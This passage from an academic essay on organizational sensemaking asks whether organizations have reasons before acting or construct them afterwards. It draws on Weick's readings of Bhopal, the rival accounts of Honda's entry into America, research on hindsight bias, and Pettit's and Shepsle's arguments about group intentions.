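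Weick's reading is itself a retrospective account. He built it from a book, a journal article and newspaper reports, all written by people who knew how the story ended, and that knowledge made some of the plant's many decisions stand out. He also chose a different starting point from Paul Shrivastava, who wrote the book. Shrivastava treated the gas leak as the triggering event, but Weick preferred the moment when someone cleaning a pipe failed to insert a metal barrier and water got into the tank. Weick's article also gives explanations that don't depend on commitment, such as the cut in operating staff from twelve to six per shift. He said he wanted to "exaggerate all possible human contributions" so that readers would spot more places to intervene, and he conceded that the result might border on hyperbole.

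More than twenty years later, Weick (2010) returned to the case in *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster*. In 1988 he had treated thought and action as closely linked, with each act at the plant teaching people something and shaping what they faced next. He now concluded that this link had broken down. People there had accepted barely plausible explanations, doubted them little and seldom revised them, and some of their action was mindless. What little enactment there was had prolonged the crisis. Unquestioned assumptions may still have played a part, but his later account suggests that inattention explains some of what he had earlier attributed to committed people defending their reasons.

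### Reasons supplied from above

At Bhopal, as at the wholesaler, people who had not chosen the course of action also had to make sense of it. Dennis Gioia and Kumar Chittipeddi coined the term "sensegiving" for a leader's attempt to influence how other people interpret a change, so that they come to see the organization as the leader would like. Their 1991 study examined a large American public university whose new president had set out to change its direction.

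In their account, the president worked out his own view of the university and then signalled it to others. Staff and other interested groups tried to understand his intentions, and some resisted. He adjusted the plan in response and sought wider support for it. The president thus had a reason before much of the change took place, while many of the staff received theirs once it was under way. He and they could therefore correctly give different answers about whether the reason came before or after the act.

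Leaders can also try to produce commitment deliberately. Schwenk (1985), in *The Manipulation of Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Creation of Commitment*, proposed that executives who want support for a strategy can encourage particular biases in the people who must carry it out, and tested parts of the idea within Staw's research on escalation. The executives may also commit themselves, because an explanation freely given to the whole organization is awkward to withdraw. If employees accept the explanation, an interviewer a year later may hear the same reason in every office and mistake it for many separate memories of why the change began.

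## How far do organizations' later accounts depart from earlier records?

When everyone in an organization gives the same reason for an action, their agreement doesn't show when that reason arose. Finding out requires comparing later accounts with earlier ones. Golden (1992) did this in *The Past Is the Past or Is It?*, asking hospital chief executives to report their hospitals' current strategies and, two years later, to recall what those strategies had been. The second report disagreed with the first in 58 percent of cases.

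Golden's findings were a problem for much of the field, because strategy researchers often ask executives what their firms did years ago and treat the answers as facts. Golden thought the errors were systematic, and suggested that executives had either forgotten or tried to put their past conduct in a good light. The second suggestion fits Weick's view that people construct accounts that protect their identity. But the executives reported what the strategy had been, not why the hospital had adopted it. An executive could correctly remember that her hospital had moved into outpatient surgery and still be wrong about the reason.

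It is also unclear how much of the 58 percent is due to memory. Questionnaires of that period often described four types of strategy, taken from Raymond Miles and Charles Snow, and asked executives to choose the one that fitted their organization. For example, a "prospector" keeps looking for new markets, while a "defender" protects the ones it has. Most organizations do some of each, so an executive might choose differently within the same week.

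A hypothetical example shows how much disagreement this could produce. Suppose every answer has a 61 percent chance of being correct and a 13 percent chance of naming each of the other three types. Two answers agree if both are correct (0.61 × 0.61, or about 37 percent) or if both contain the same mistake (3 × 0.13 × 0.13, or about 5 percent). They disagree in the remaining 58 percent of cases, even though nobody has forgotten anything or tried to look good.

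Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the hospital study and concluded that the situation was "not so dire". They argued that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure is adequately reliable, which roughly means that people give the same answer when asked the same question twice. An executive is presumably more consistent about whether her hospital opened a cardiac unit than about whether it was a prospector.

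This objection weakens the 58 percent figure but does not refute it. Golden described the earlier reports as validated, and if all of them were correct, the executives' later reports were right only 42 percent of the time. Imprecise questions should also produce errors in every direction, so they can't fully explain errors that tend in one direction. The safest conclusion is that executives' later descriptions of strategy are often unreliable, and that we don't know how much of this comes from looking back.

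### Credit and blame in annual reports

Companies explain their results to shareholders every year, so there are many official accounts to study. Researchers usually read the chief executive's letter and mark each passage that links a result to a cause. If the wholesaler's chief executive wrote that sales rose because of a new delivery service, a coder would record a good result with a cause inside the company. A fall in profits attributed to a dock strike would count as a bad result with an outside cause.

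In *Attributions in the Board Room* (1983), James Bettman and Barton Weitz coded the letters in 181 annual reports this way, and also recorded whether each cause seemed lasting and whether managers could have controlled it. Companies were more likely to attribute bad results than good ones to outside, temporary and uncontrollable causes. In a similar study of 81 companies, *The Justification of Organizational Performance* (1983), Barry Staw, Pamela McKechnie and Sheila Puffer found that both successful and unsuccessful companies explained their results in self-serving ways.

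Staw and his colleagues interpreted the pattern as self-justification, and a chief executive does have reasons to protect himself in a signed public letter. But the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross had argued in 1975 that people could produce the same pattern through honest inference. Managers plan for success, so even one with no pride at stake might credit a new delivery service when sales rise after it opens, and look for an obstacle, such as a dock strike, when sales fall despite it.

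Bettman and Weitz's evidence was mixed, and later studies disagree. Clapham and Schwenk's 1991 study of American annual reports and Tsang's 2002 study of companies in Singapore favoured honest inference, while Clatworthy and Jones (2003) and Aerts (2005) found more support for self-protection. Culture may also matter. Hooghiemstra's *The Construction of Reality* (2003) analysed 278 shareholder letters from different countries because psychologists had begun to suspect that self-serving explanations were more typical of western societies than of eastern ones.

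An explanation can be both self-serving and true. To call it biased, a researcher needs to know what really caused the result, and the letters don't show that. Michael Kimbrough and Isabel Wang (2014) partly got around this problem in *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?* by studying how the stock market reacted when companies blamed outside conditions for bad earnings. Investors punished these companies less when more of their competitors were also reporting bad news. This is consistent with investors thinking some of the excuses were sound, though investors can be wrong.

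In a 1984 article, Salancik and Meindl compared 18 years of annual reports from firms with stable performance and firms with unstable performance. Managers of the unstable firms claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more than managers of the stable firms did, and they seemed reluctant to attribute poor performance to events beyond their control. If they had mainly wanted to avoid blame, they should have blamed outside events more often than managers of the stable firms did. Salancik and Meindl concluded that the managers of unstable firms lacked real control and were trying to look as though they had it.

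This is plausible, since shareholders may prefer a manager who made a mistake and can correct it to one whose results depend on the weather. But if taking blame and avoiding it both count as managing impressions, it is hard to say what a sincere letter would look like. The conclusion also holds only if managers of unstable firms had little control. If their decisions caused some of the swings, they were telling the truth when they took the blame for them.

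None of these studies compared a letter with an earlier record from the same company, such as the minutes of the board meeting about the bad year. They also dealt mostly with why results were good or bad, whereas Weick's theory concerns why people acted as they did. The studies show that companies choose among the available causes in patterned ways, but not that managers believed one thing at the time and wrote another later.

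### Two stories about Honda

The most disputed case in business strategy is about what Honda intended when it entered the American market. In 1959 the Japanese motorcycle maker, then eleven years old, sent Kihachiro Kawashima and two assistants to Los Angeles to open a subsidiary. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) reports that the subsidiary sold 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 and 227,600 in 1965.

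The British government later commissioned the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, to explain why Britain's motorcycle industry was collapsing. The consultants argued in 1975 that Honda had lowered its costs by producing small motorcycles in huge numbers at home, then used those low costs as a "springboard" into foreign markets. Harvard Business School turned the report into a teaching case, in which Honda appeared to have followed a clear and logical strategy from the start.

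Richard Pascale, an American management scholar, interviewed the managers who had been there and published a very different story in 1984. Kawashima told him they had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". They had brought four models in equal numbers and expected the larger ones to sell best. Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, retells the managers' explanation that Soichiro Honda, the company's founder, was especially confident in the larger models because their handlebars looked like the eyebrows of Buddha.

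American riders then rode Honda's large motorcycles harder than Japanese riders did, and the machines began to leak oil and suffer clutch failures. The managers had been riding the smallest model, the 50cc Super Cub, around Los Angeles to save money. Passers-by took an interest, and a department store buyer approached them. With the larger machines under recall, the managers turned to the Super Cub, the only model they had left. Even the slogan, "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", came from a university student. Kawashima at first preferred a rival advertising proposal, and his head of sales had to persuade him to change his mind.

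Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, made the Honda story a leading example of "emergent" strategy, a pattern of action that no one intended. Like Weick's map story, it changed as others retold it. In *Learning from Japan?*, Mair (1999) found later authors who claimed that Honda had brought Super Cubs to America only for its own staff to ride. But by Kawashima's account, Super Cubs made up a quarter of the first shipment, which would be 75 of 300 machines.

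The consultants' version is weak evidence that Honda planned its entry into America, because they hardly examined that entry. Mair found that, apart from some price graphs, the 120-page report covered it in two short passages. Most of the analysis concerned the late 1960s and early 1970s, when Honda was already large. The consultants had no figures for Honda's costs, so they inferred them from falling prices. Much of the detail that made the entry look carefully planned came from the Harvard case, which Pascale quoted at length as an example of the view he opposed. Michael Goold, one of the consultants, later conceded that they had not analysed how Honda arrived at its strategy. They had seen Honda's results, which readers took as evidence of its intentions.

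A different weakness of Pascale's version is that his witnesses were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and their recollections do not entirely agree. Kawashima told Pascale that the department store was Sears. Takayuki Kobayashi, who had gone with him to Los Angeles, told Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron that he remembered an offer from Montgomery Ward and none from Sears. In a 1998 interview for Honda's own oral history, Kawashima mentioned both. There may well have been two offers, as Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron conclude, but nobody has produced a letter from either store.

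Other evidence also suggests that Honda planned more than its managers described. In a company history cited by Mair, Tetsuo Sakiya writes that Takeo Fujisawa, Soichiro Honda's business partner and chief strategist, had meant the Super Cub from the start to be important for competing in America. Fujisawa had also overruled managers who wanted to concentrate on Europe and Asia. In 1952, he had bypassed motorcycle dealers in Japan by selling an earlier small model through bicycle shops, so his staff in America were adapting a method the company knew when they put Super Cubs in sporting goods stores.

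In 1960 Honda opened a factory that could mass-produce the Super Cub cheaply. Fujisawa said that by adding it, the company was creating opportunities to grow into "an international Honda". His use of the present tense suggests that he said this at the time, which would make it better evidence of intention than anything in the interviews. It shows that he wanted to sell abroad, but not that he expected Americans to buy the smallest model. Richard Rumelt, an American strategy scholar, argued similarly about the whole debate in 1996, saying that the consultants' data could not prove intention and that Pascale's could not rule out a coherent logic behind Honda's expansion.

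Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron offer a third explanation. In the spring of 1960, Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, about half the subsidiary's total sales that year. Kawashima refused without consulting Fujisawa. A manager who seized whatever chance came along would have been unlikely to refuse, and Fujisawa had given no orders for Kawashima to follow. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron think Kawashima did what he had seen Fujisawa do. In Japan, Fujisawa had dropped a large and profitable customer for Honda's engines because he did not want another firm to dictate Honda's production.

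On this reading, Kawashima had a reason before he acted, even though nobody had planned the act. Decades afterwards, both he and Kobayashi said they had not wanted to depend on a big distributor, but it is easy to fit a successful sales decision to a respected mentor's example. The explanation is weaker still for Kawashima's later demand that dealers pay on delivery. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron found no statement from either man explaining it. Fujisawa had made the same demand for earlier models but not for the Super Cub in Japan, so his example supported either choice.

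Kay, a British economist, concludes that "there is no true story and no point in debating what it might be". He thinks only the naive would believe either of the original accounts, and that the managers must have laughed when Pascale wrote down the eyebrows of Buddha. He is right to distrust both accounts, but his conclusion is too sweeping, because a letter or budget from 1959 could show whether Kawashima then expected the Super Cub to sell.

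The managers' readiness to admit mistakes and talk about leaking oil may not make their account more reliable, because such a story could also make them look good. Kawashima told Pascale that the American venture suited the culture of "success against all odds" that Soichiro Honda had encouraged, and in a company with that culture, a story of early disasters can be as flattering as one of brilliant planning.

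### How knowing the outcome changes what people remember

The consultants and the managers could both have been sincere. In 1975 the American psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgments. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, participants read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some did not learn how the war ended, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Others read the same passage with one of those outcomes stated as fact, and estimated how likely each outcome had been given the events described.

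People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a chance of about 34 percent on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21 percent among people given no outcome and 38 percent among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. The four outcomes were incompatible, so most of the groups that were given one were adjusting their views to something that never happened. The groups also differed over which facts in the passage were relevant, depending on the ending they had read, which resembles the selective use of cues that Weick described.

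Fischhoff then told new participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the outcome they had read as more likely than uninformed people did. Hindsight bias can therefore change an account without any wish to deceive, because people cannot easily set aside what they know, even when asked to. The result has held up better than Staw's. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*, repeated this second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias again.

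A related study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth is closer to what happens in organizations, because it compared people's memories with their own earlier answers. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later, they tried to remember their estimates. Most remembered giving higher estimates than they actually had for events they believed had happened.

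Hindsight bias could explain part of what Golden found, if executives who knew how a strategy had turned out remembered being clearer about it than they had been. It also fits the consultants' account of Honda, which makes a success that surprised the people who were there look like the natural result of low costs. It does not explain why Kawashima recalled expecting the Super Cub to do badly, which makes his account slightly more credible.

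But the experiments are about how likely an event seemed, not why anyone acted. After the flood, the wholesaler's directors might sincerely believe they had always thought a flood quite likely. To believe in "our two-site strategy", they would also have to think they leased the second building because of that risk. Hindsight bias makes this second belief easier to accept, because a danger that now seems obvious looks like one a sensible firm would have planned for. Fischhoff did not test whether people take this further step.

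### Forgotten, left out or never there

A later account can differ from an earlier record because somebody misremembered, because the account left something out, or because nobody had a reason for acting at the time.

Suppose the wholesaler's finance director recalls that the firm leased the second building after the flood. The date on the lease proves him wrong, but his mistake doesn't show whether the warehouse manager had a reason for signing it. The hospital executives' changed answers are the same kind of evidence, to the extent that they reflect memory at all.

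The wholesaler's annual report could mislead even if its writers remembered everything correctly, because it leaves out the blocked aisles. Proving such an omission requires a record of the missing reason, which the studies of shareholder letters did not have. Interviews are also selective. *Learning from Surprising Observations in Management* (Jönsson and Jönsson, 2024) analysed two sets of interviews with prominent Swedish industrial leaders, conducted thirty years apart, and found that their accounts often centred on surprising situations. If that is typical, researchers who rely on interviews will hear a lot about moments when leaders had to work out what was going on, and much less about ordinary decisions.

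It is much harder to show that nobody had a reason. Minutes may give a meeting's main points and omit the discussion around them, according to slides from the 2014 conference of the European Group for Organizational Studies (EGOS). This limits even official inquiries, which can demand more papers than most researchers see.

Honda comes closest to a case of this kind, because Kawashima, the man in charge, said outright that there was no strategy. Yet he also told Pascale that before leaving for Los Angeles he had given Fujisawa a rough target of winning 10 percent of American motorcycle imports over several years. So even in the version that credits planning least, the managers had a reason for going to America. They had no reason at first to rely on the small motorcycle, but they acquired one when the large ones broke down, before they began to push the Super Cub in earnest. Better evidence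 would come from an observer who was present before an organization acted and found that its members could not say what the act was for.

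## Do organizations ever have their reasons before they act?

The main objection to Weick is that organizations deliberate before they act. Their members draw up budgets, order forecasts, argue over proposals and send some back, and much of this looks like an attempt to settle why the organization should act.

In 2013 the management scholars Sarah Kaplan and Wanda Orlikowski published a field study of five strategy projects at a communications company whose industry was in crisis. Managers there disagreed about what might happen next, what was then at stake, and even what had already happened. They could act only once they had settled on an account that linked past, present and future and that they found coherent, plausible and acceptable. When they could not settle on one, the work stalled, though this sometimes pushed them to look for new interpretations.

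This case is better evidence about timing than either story of Honda's success, because no researcher was watching Honda's managers in 1959. It counts against the act-first slogan, since these managers needed an account before they could act. Weick could fairly answer that they reinterpreted the past along the way and settled for a plausible account, much as he would expect. The evidence also comes from only one company, which was in trouble, so people there presumably had more to argue about than usual.

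### Aims and background causes

Alfred Schutz, whose ideas about time Weick borrowed, distinguished two kinds of motive that bear on the objection. An *in-order-to motive* is the aim someone holds while acting, which they picture as already achieved. A *because-motive* is something in the person's past or surroundings that led them to adopt that aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz* explains that people can discover because-motives only by looking back at what came before a decision.

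If someone asks the warehouse manager what he is doing as he signs the lease, he will say he is getting the pallets out of the aisles. That is his in-order-to motive, and he can state it without hindsight because the clear aisles are still in the future. Suppose that ten years earlier, at another firm, he saw a colleague trip over a pallet and break her hip. The accident helps explain why he would not put up with blocked aisles for a few more months, as another manager might have. But he is not thinking about the accident while he is thinking about floor space. To notice its influence, he has to treat his decision as already made and ask what led up to it.

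So the manager needs hindsight only to know his because-motive. The accident happened long before the lease, but he can recognize its influence only after he has made up his mind. He could do so on the drive to the landlord's office, without waiting to see how the lease turns out.

Schutz also warned against treating the outcome of an act as its motive, as the wholesaler's directors did, without asking what the person was aiming at. The aim may have changed along the way, or events may have produced a result that nobody intended. One of his favourite examples, borrowed from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, was of a man who wavers among several options, changing them as he goes, and later remembers choosing between two clear ones. His memory oversimplifies the choice, but he did have aims before he made it.

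### Making sense of the future

Dennis Gioia, who had studied the university president with Chittipeddi, raised the objection with Ajay Mehra in a 1996 review of Weick's *Sensemaking in Organizations*. They accepted that people make sense of the past, but argued that people also try to shape what they might do next by imagining a desirable, if vague, future and moving towards it.

Gioia, Kevin Corley and Tommaso Fabbri argued in 2002 that organizations revise their own histories to suit the future they want. In 2010 Robert Gephart, Cagri Topal and Zhen Zhang described "future-oriented sensemaking", in which people use conversation to form a shared picture of things that do not exist yet. In their 2015 review, *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective*, Sandberg and Tsoukas listed the neglect of prospective sensemaking among the field's main limitations.

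Failed plans are perhaps the best evidence that organizations sometimes have their reasons before they act. Suppose the wholesaler's budget for the year of the lease had forecast that the second building would pay for itself within six months, and it never did. Nobody could have made up that forecast to fit the result. Researchers who study only successes will seldom see such a mismatch, because the original aim and the later justification can look much the same.

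Weick accepted that people think about the future, but he adopted Schutz's point that planners do so in the future perfect, looking back on an act they imagine as finished. The blog post *Sensemaking, Foresight and Risk Management* quotes his reason for thinking this helps. Someone who imagines the steps leading to an outcome will probably include some that people have taken before, and these call up memories of similar experiences. A manager who says "we will open a second site" may picture almost nothing. If she says "by March we will have opened a second site", she has to fill in details such as the lease, the shelving and the first delivery, most of which she has dealt with before.

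This is a believable description of how people plan, but it doesn't answer the objection, because people only imagine looking back, and they do so before they act. If the manager writes in a February email that she wants room for the autumn stock, the email is evidence against the claim that the firm found its reason after it acted.

Weick could defend the claim by counting imagined looking back as "retrospective" too. But every plan would then be retrospective by definition, so no email or other evidence could count against the claim, and it would no longer help anyone decide whether to look for the firm's reasons before the lease or after it.

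Weick came close to admitting this. In *My Own Book Review*, his 2015 review of the 1979 book, he placed theories on a clock face by how general, accurate and simple they were, so that a theory with any two of these qualities sat far from the third. His example of a general and simple statement was "it's all nothing but retrospective sensemaking", and he noted that accuracy disappeared there. He explained that he had jumped to such statements to drive home a point. It therefore seems fairer to treat the sweeping version as a provocation and test the narrower one.

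The same blog post describes R. B. MacKay's answer to Weick, that sensemaking can be prospective when people ask "what if" about the future. Before the flood, the wholesaler's directors might have asked what they would do if the main warehouse closed for three weeks. They would have drawn on their memories of how staff pack and ship orders. But if they had then leased the second building, their reason would have been a closure they had only imagined.

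### Skilled work that nobody stops to explain

Weick and the critics who stress planning mostly write about moments when someone stops to work out what is going on. Sandberg and Tsoukas (2020), in *Sensemaking Reconsidered*, object that people do much of their skilled work without stopping to think about it before or after.

Sandberg and Tsoukas illustrate their types of sensemaking with a nickel plant where operators feed a ball mill, a rotating drum that grinds ore. While the mill runs well, the operators respond to it without deliberating (immanent sensemaking). When something briefly disturbs the feed, they pay attention to it but carry on working (involved-deliberate sensemaking). If the trouble persists, they step back and consider how the parts of the machine affect one another (detached-deliberate sensemaking). If they still can't fix it, outside engineers may come in and explain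 the fault from the standpoint of their own profession (representational sensemaking). Members of public inquiries also engage in this last type.

Most research on sensemaking starts with an interruption, so it misses the periods when work goes smoothly. A field study of Swedish home care workers, which Sandberg and Tsoukas also discuss, gives an idea of what happens then. Experienced workers had a sense of where an encounter was heading and adjusted to their elderly clients by feel, for the sake of what was good for each person. A worker who takes a man's arm on the stairs may never think about it again, and nobody will ask her to explain it.

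That is equally a problem for the view that organizations run on accounts made after the fact and the view that people decide first and then act. Sandberg and Tsoukas hold that explicit beliefs and desires emerge only when something interrupts the work. But the care worker can respond to the man's unsteadiness without putting it into words, and in that case his unsteadiness is her motivating reason. People can therefore have reasons before they act without having plans. Reasons like hers are hard to study because they leave almost no record at the time.

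It is unclear how much of an organization's work people do without deliberating. Sandberg and Tsoukas argue from philosophy, mainly Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, and use other researchers' field studies as illustrations. They do not try to measure this share, which is surely larger on a hospital ward than in a planning department.

Sandberg and Tsoukas's example of deliberation in the middle of action is the US Airways flight that struck birds soon after takeoff and landed on the Hudson River in January 2009. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, tried to restart the engines and learned from the failure what kind of emergency he was in, which is retrospective in Weick's sense. But he also considered LaGuardia airport, then Teterboro, and rejected both before he chose the river. Sandberg and Tsoukas rely on his later interview and memoir, which would be weak evidence alone. However, on the cockpit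 recording he turns down a runway at Teterboro and tells the controller they are going to be in the Hudson, so he had his reason before he landed, even with very little time.

### Does analysis beforehand make any difference?

A defender of Weick might say that planning meetings are mostly ritual and that managers would do much the same without them. If so, careful analysis should not improve how managers' decisions turn out.

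Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, tested this by following 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies. They measured procedural rationality, which is how far managers gathered relevant information and relied on analysis of it, and political behaviour, such as using power or pursuing hidden agendas. They judged a decision's success by how far it achieved the objectives managers had set when they made it. Managers who gathered and analysed information made more successful decisions, and those who engaged in politics made less successful ones, even after controlling for how favourable the business environment was and how well the company had carried out the decision.

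This is hard to reconcile with the idea that analysis is only for show, but it doesn't prove that the analysis supplied the reason for the decision. Capable managers might both analyse more and choose better, or the analysis might have improved the details of a choice they had already made. Hindsight could also lead executives to remember the process as more careful than it was when a decision went well. Following decisions over time reduces that risk if researchers ask about the process before the results are known.

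Managers may also produce analysis without relying on it. Ann Langley's *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”* (MIT Sloan Management Review) reported that conflict and uncertainty led people to generate more analysis, which sometimes had little effect on their decisions. Langley acknowledged that other scholars associate formal analysis with low conflict and low uncertainty. She cited, for example, Dean and Sharfman's *Procedural Rationality in the Strategic Decision-Making Process* (1993), a study of 57 decisions that linked the rationality of the process to the uncertainty of the issue, among other factors. Both could be right if managers facing an uncertain issue order more reports but trust them less.

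The benefits of analysis may also depend on the industry. James Fredrickson found in 1984 that paint companies with more comprehensive decision processes performed better. In the less stable sawmill industry, he and Terence Mitchell found the opposite. If analysis goes out of date before anyone can use it, a firm may do better to try something and watch what happens, which is roughly what Weick recommended.

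### When the act does come first

Weick's description fits best when people face something new, could interpret it in several ways, and have no time to discuss it. One of his cases was the 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana. As the fire closed in, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire to clear a safer area, and yelled at his second-in-command to move into that area. The man yelled back "to hell with that" and ran. The rest of the crew ran too, and most of them died. Dodge presumably knew what his fire was for when he lit it, but the others could have made sense of it only afterwards.

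Holt and Cornelissen's *Sensemaking revisited* uses Heidegger's philosophy to reexamine Mann Gulch, and emphasizes people's exposure to unknown possibilities more than looking back. That emphasis seems right for a truly new situation. Weick's future-perfect planners fill in their plans with steps they remember, so people without such memories may have to act before they can say much about why.

Speed or novelty alone does not make people act before they have a reason. Sullenberger had options in mind within moments, and the F-15 pilots over Iraq had a reason, though a mistaken one, before they fired. In a 1989 study of microcomputer firms, Kathleen Eisenhardt found that the executives who decided fastest used more information and considered more alternatives than slower ones. The managers Kaplan and Orlikowski studied did the most work on their accounts of past, present and future when their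 strategies departed furthest from what the company was already doing. People who face something new but have time to talk and colleagues to persuade may do more of their reasoning before they act.

Organizations are most likely to have reasons before they act when the work is routine, expensive or subject to formal approval. In routine work, people mostly follow purposes settled long ago and don't need a new explanation for what they do. Expensive projects give people a motive to think first, and approval procedures require them to write something down. What they write may still justify a choice they have already made in private, so a dated proposal proves that somebody stated a reason before the act, but not that the reason influenced the decision.

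The wholesaler's lease was too small to require most of this. It ran for a year, and nobody asked the manager for a written case. If he had wanted to buy the building, the directors would probably have demanded one, and anyone who doubted that the reason was a two-site strategy could have checked whether it mentioned a flood.

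## Does reconstructing an organization's reasons discover anything that existed beforehand?

Even an investigator who has all the evidence that the researchers on Honda lacked, including dated emails, a recording of the crucial meeting and truthful witnesses, may be unable to say why the organization acted. This is because a majority can support an action even when a majority rejects each reason for it.

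Suppose a company's three directors are deciding whether to buy a smaller firm. They agree that it is worth buying if it would bring either valuable patents or valuable customers. Director A thinks the patents are valuable but expects the customers to leave. Director B thinks the customers are valuable but the patents are worthless. Director C thinks the firm would bring neither valuable patents nor valuable customers.

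| Director | Valuable patents? | Valuable customers? | Buy the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The directors vote once, on whether to buy, and the motion passes by two to one. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2003) imagines a court case with the same pattern. Three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. Two of them favour a retrial, but on different grounds, and a majority rejects each ground.

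An investigator could discover a good deal about the purchase that was true before the company made it. The minutes would show the votes, and emails from before the meeting might show what each director believed. She could also establish that the motion would have failed if either A or B had changed their mind.

But the company has to explain in its press release why "we" bought the firm. If it cites "its patents and its customers", it gives a reason that no director accepted, because none of them thought the firm would bring both. If it cites only the patents, it gives a reason that two of the three rejected. A and B both believed that the firm would bring patents *or* customers, but they disagreed about which. Few companies would put that in a press release, so the shared reason they give instead exists for the first time in the official account.

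The result also depends on the voting procedure. If the chair had asked the directors to vote separately on the patents and the customers, and had then applied their agreed rule, both reasons would have failed by two to one and the company would not have bought the firm. Pettit calls this a premise-centred procedure, and a single vote on the purchase a conclusion-centred one. The directors' beliefs are the same in both cases, so any explanation of the purchase has to include the voting procedure, although it was nobody's reason for buying.

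Pettit points out that a group can also make its views consistent by keeping its conclusion and changing its mind about a premise. Suppose the directors stand by the purchase and still think the patents are worthless. By their own rule, they must then accept that the customers are valuable. This reasoning is logical, and a board might also use it to find a reason after acting, by working back from the purchase to a belief that would make sense of it.

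### Do reasons exist only in accounts?

Weick calls it "nonsense" to judge a construction of past experience right or wrong, which suggests that an organization has no reason for an action until someone constructs one. Many of his readers take a similar view. *Making Sense of Sensemaking in Organization Studies* (Brown, Colville and Pye, 2015), for example, describes a field interested in how people "appropriate and enact their 'realities'".

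The best argument for this view is that the past contains too much material. Before the purchase, the directors had hopes, habits, half-finished conversations and hundreds of emails. Nothing in it marks where the story of the purchase begins, or which considerations were reasons rather than background. A writer has to choose, and two writers could choose differently without either getting a fact wrong.

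The argument is convincing about the board's shared reason but much less so about A's. If A wrote the day before the meeting that the patents alone justified the price, then an account that says he voted for the purchase because of the customers is wrong. Whoever writes the account chooses which facts to report, but those facts already existed. The general version of the view also undermines itself, because we can show that the kitchen wholesaler's directors invented their two-site strategy only if we can say what they had in mind before the flood, and our answer has to be more than another construction.

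People present at the same events often tell different stories about them. In *Making sense of sensemaking narratives*, Brown, Stacey and Nandhakumar (2008) found that members of one project team gave accounts that partly agreed and partly conflicted. They argued that people shape these accounts as they work out who they are. But we cannot tell from conflicting accounts whether the members had different reasons all along or developed different stories later.

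### A "they" or an "it"

On a more moderate view, A and B had reasons but the board had none. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle defended this view of the US Congress in his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". Courts often ask what Congress intended by a law. Shepsle thought the question had no answer, because a winning majority may have as many reasons as it has members. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) illustrates the problem with two legislators who vote for the same policy, one because she thinks it will work and the other because he expects it to give him political cover while achieving little.

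Shepsle also argued that a majority may not have a stable preference. Suppose one legislator ranks three bills X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If they vote on X against Y and then put the winner up against Z, they pass Z. If they start with Y against Z and put the winner up against X, they pass X. Whoever sets the order of voting therefore decides the outcome, so calling that outcome the will of the majority would be misleading.

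Similar doubts are common among legal scholars, and not only among textualists, who think judges should stick closely to the words of a law. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that several rival schools all hold that Congress has no actual intention about the kind of hard question that usually reaches a court. This is a narrower claim than that Congress never intends anything.

Several critics have answered Shepsle. Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey argued that Congress is more stable than the voting theory predicts. Timothy Grinsell pointed out that one person who judges by several criteria can also have circular preferences, yet nobody concludes that such a person has no intentions. Victoria Nourse, in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, objects to what she calls "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups make decisions, and that we should find their intent by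 working out what those decisions meant in context instead of looking for an imaginary mind.

Doerfler's objection is more useful for thinking about companies. He argues that people can have matching intentions without having a shared intention. Two strangers who walk side by side through a park both intend to walk there, but they do not intend to walk together. A group can also have an intention that most of its members have never thought about. For example, a corporation can intend to settle a lawsuit that only its chief lawyer knows about, because its members have agreed to leave legal strategy to her.

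Doerfler thinks that members of Congress have made no such agreement, because they do not treat the views of a bill's sponsors as binding on everyone who votes for it. He therefore shares Shepsle's doubts about Congress, and recommends that judges read a law as if a single author had written it while knowing that this is a fiction. But his grounds for doubt do not apply to most firms, which delegate constantly.

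If the wholesaler's directors had put the warehouse manager in charge of floor space, his reason for leasing the second building was arguably the firm's reason too. That reason existed before the lease, even if no director had heard about the blocked aisles. The three directors who bought the smaller firm delegated nothing, so Shepsle's description fits them better.

### Groups that vote on their reasons

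Pettit, who developed much of this theory with Christian List, thinks that a group can also have reasons that belong to no single member. He describes a company whose employees own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if three premises hold: the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Of three employees, one doubts the first premise, another the second and another the third, so each opposes the sacrifice. But each premise has a majority of two to one, so if they vote on the premises, they give up the pay rise.

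In an official account of this decision, the company could truthfully say that it acted because the danger was serious, the protection effective and the loss bearable. No employee believed all three, yet the company had adopted all three before it acted. Pettit does not think this requires a group mind separate from the members, because what the group judged follows from what each member judged and which procedure they accepted. An investigator could discover the group's reason from a record of the votes and the rules.

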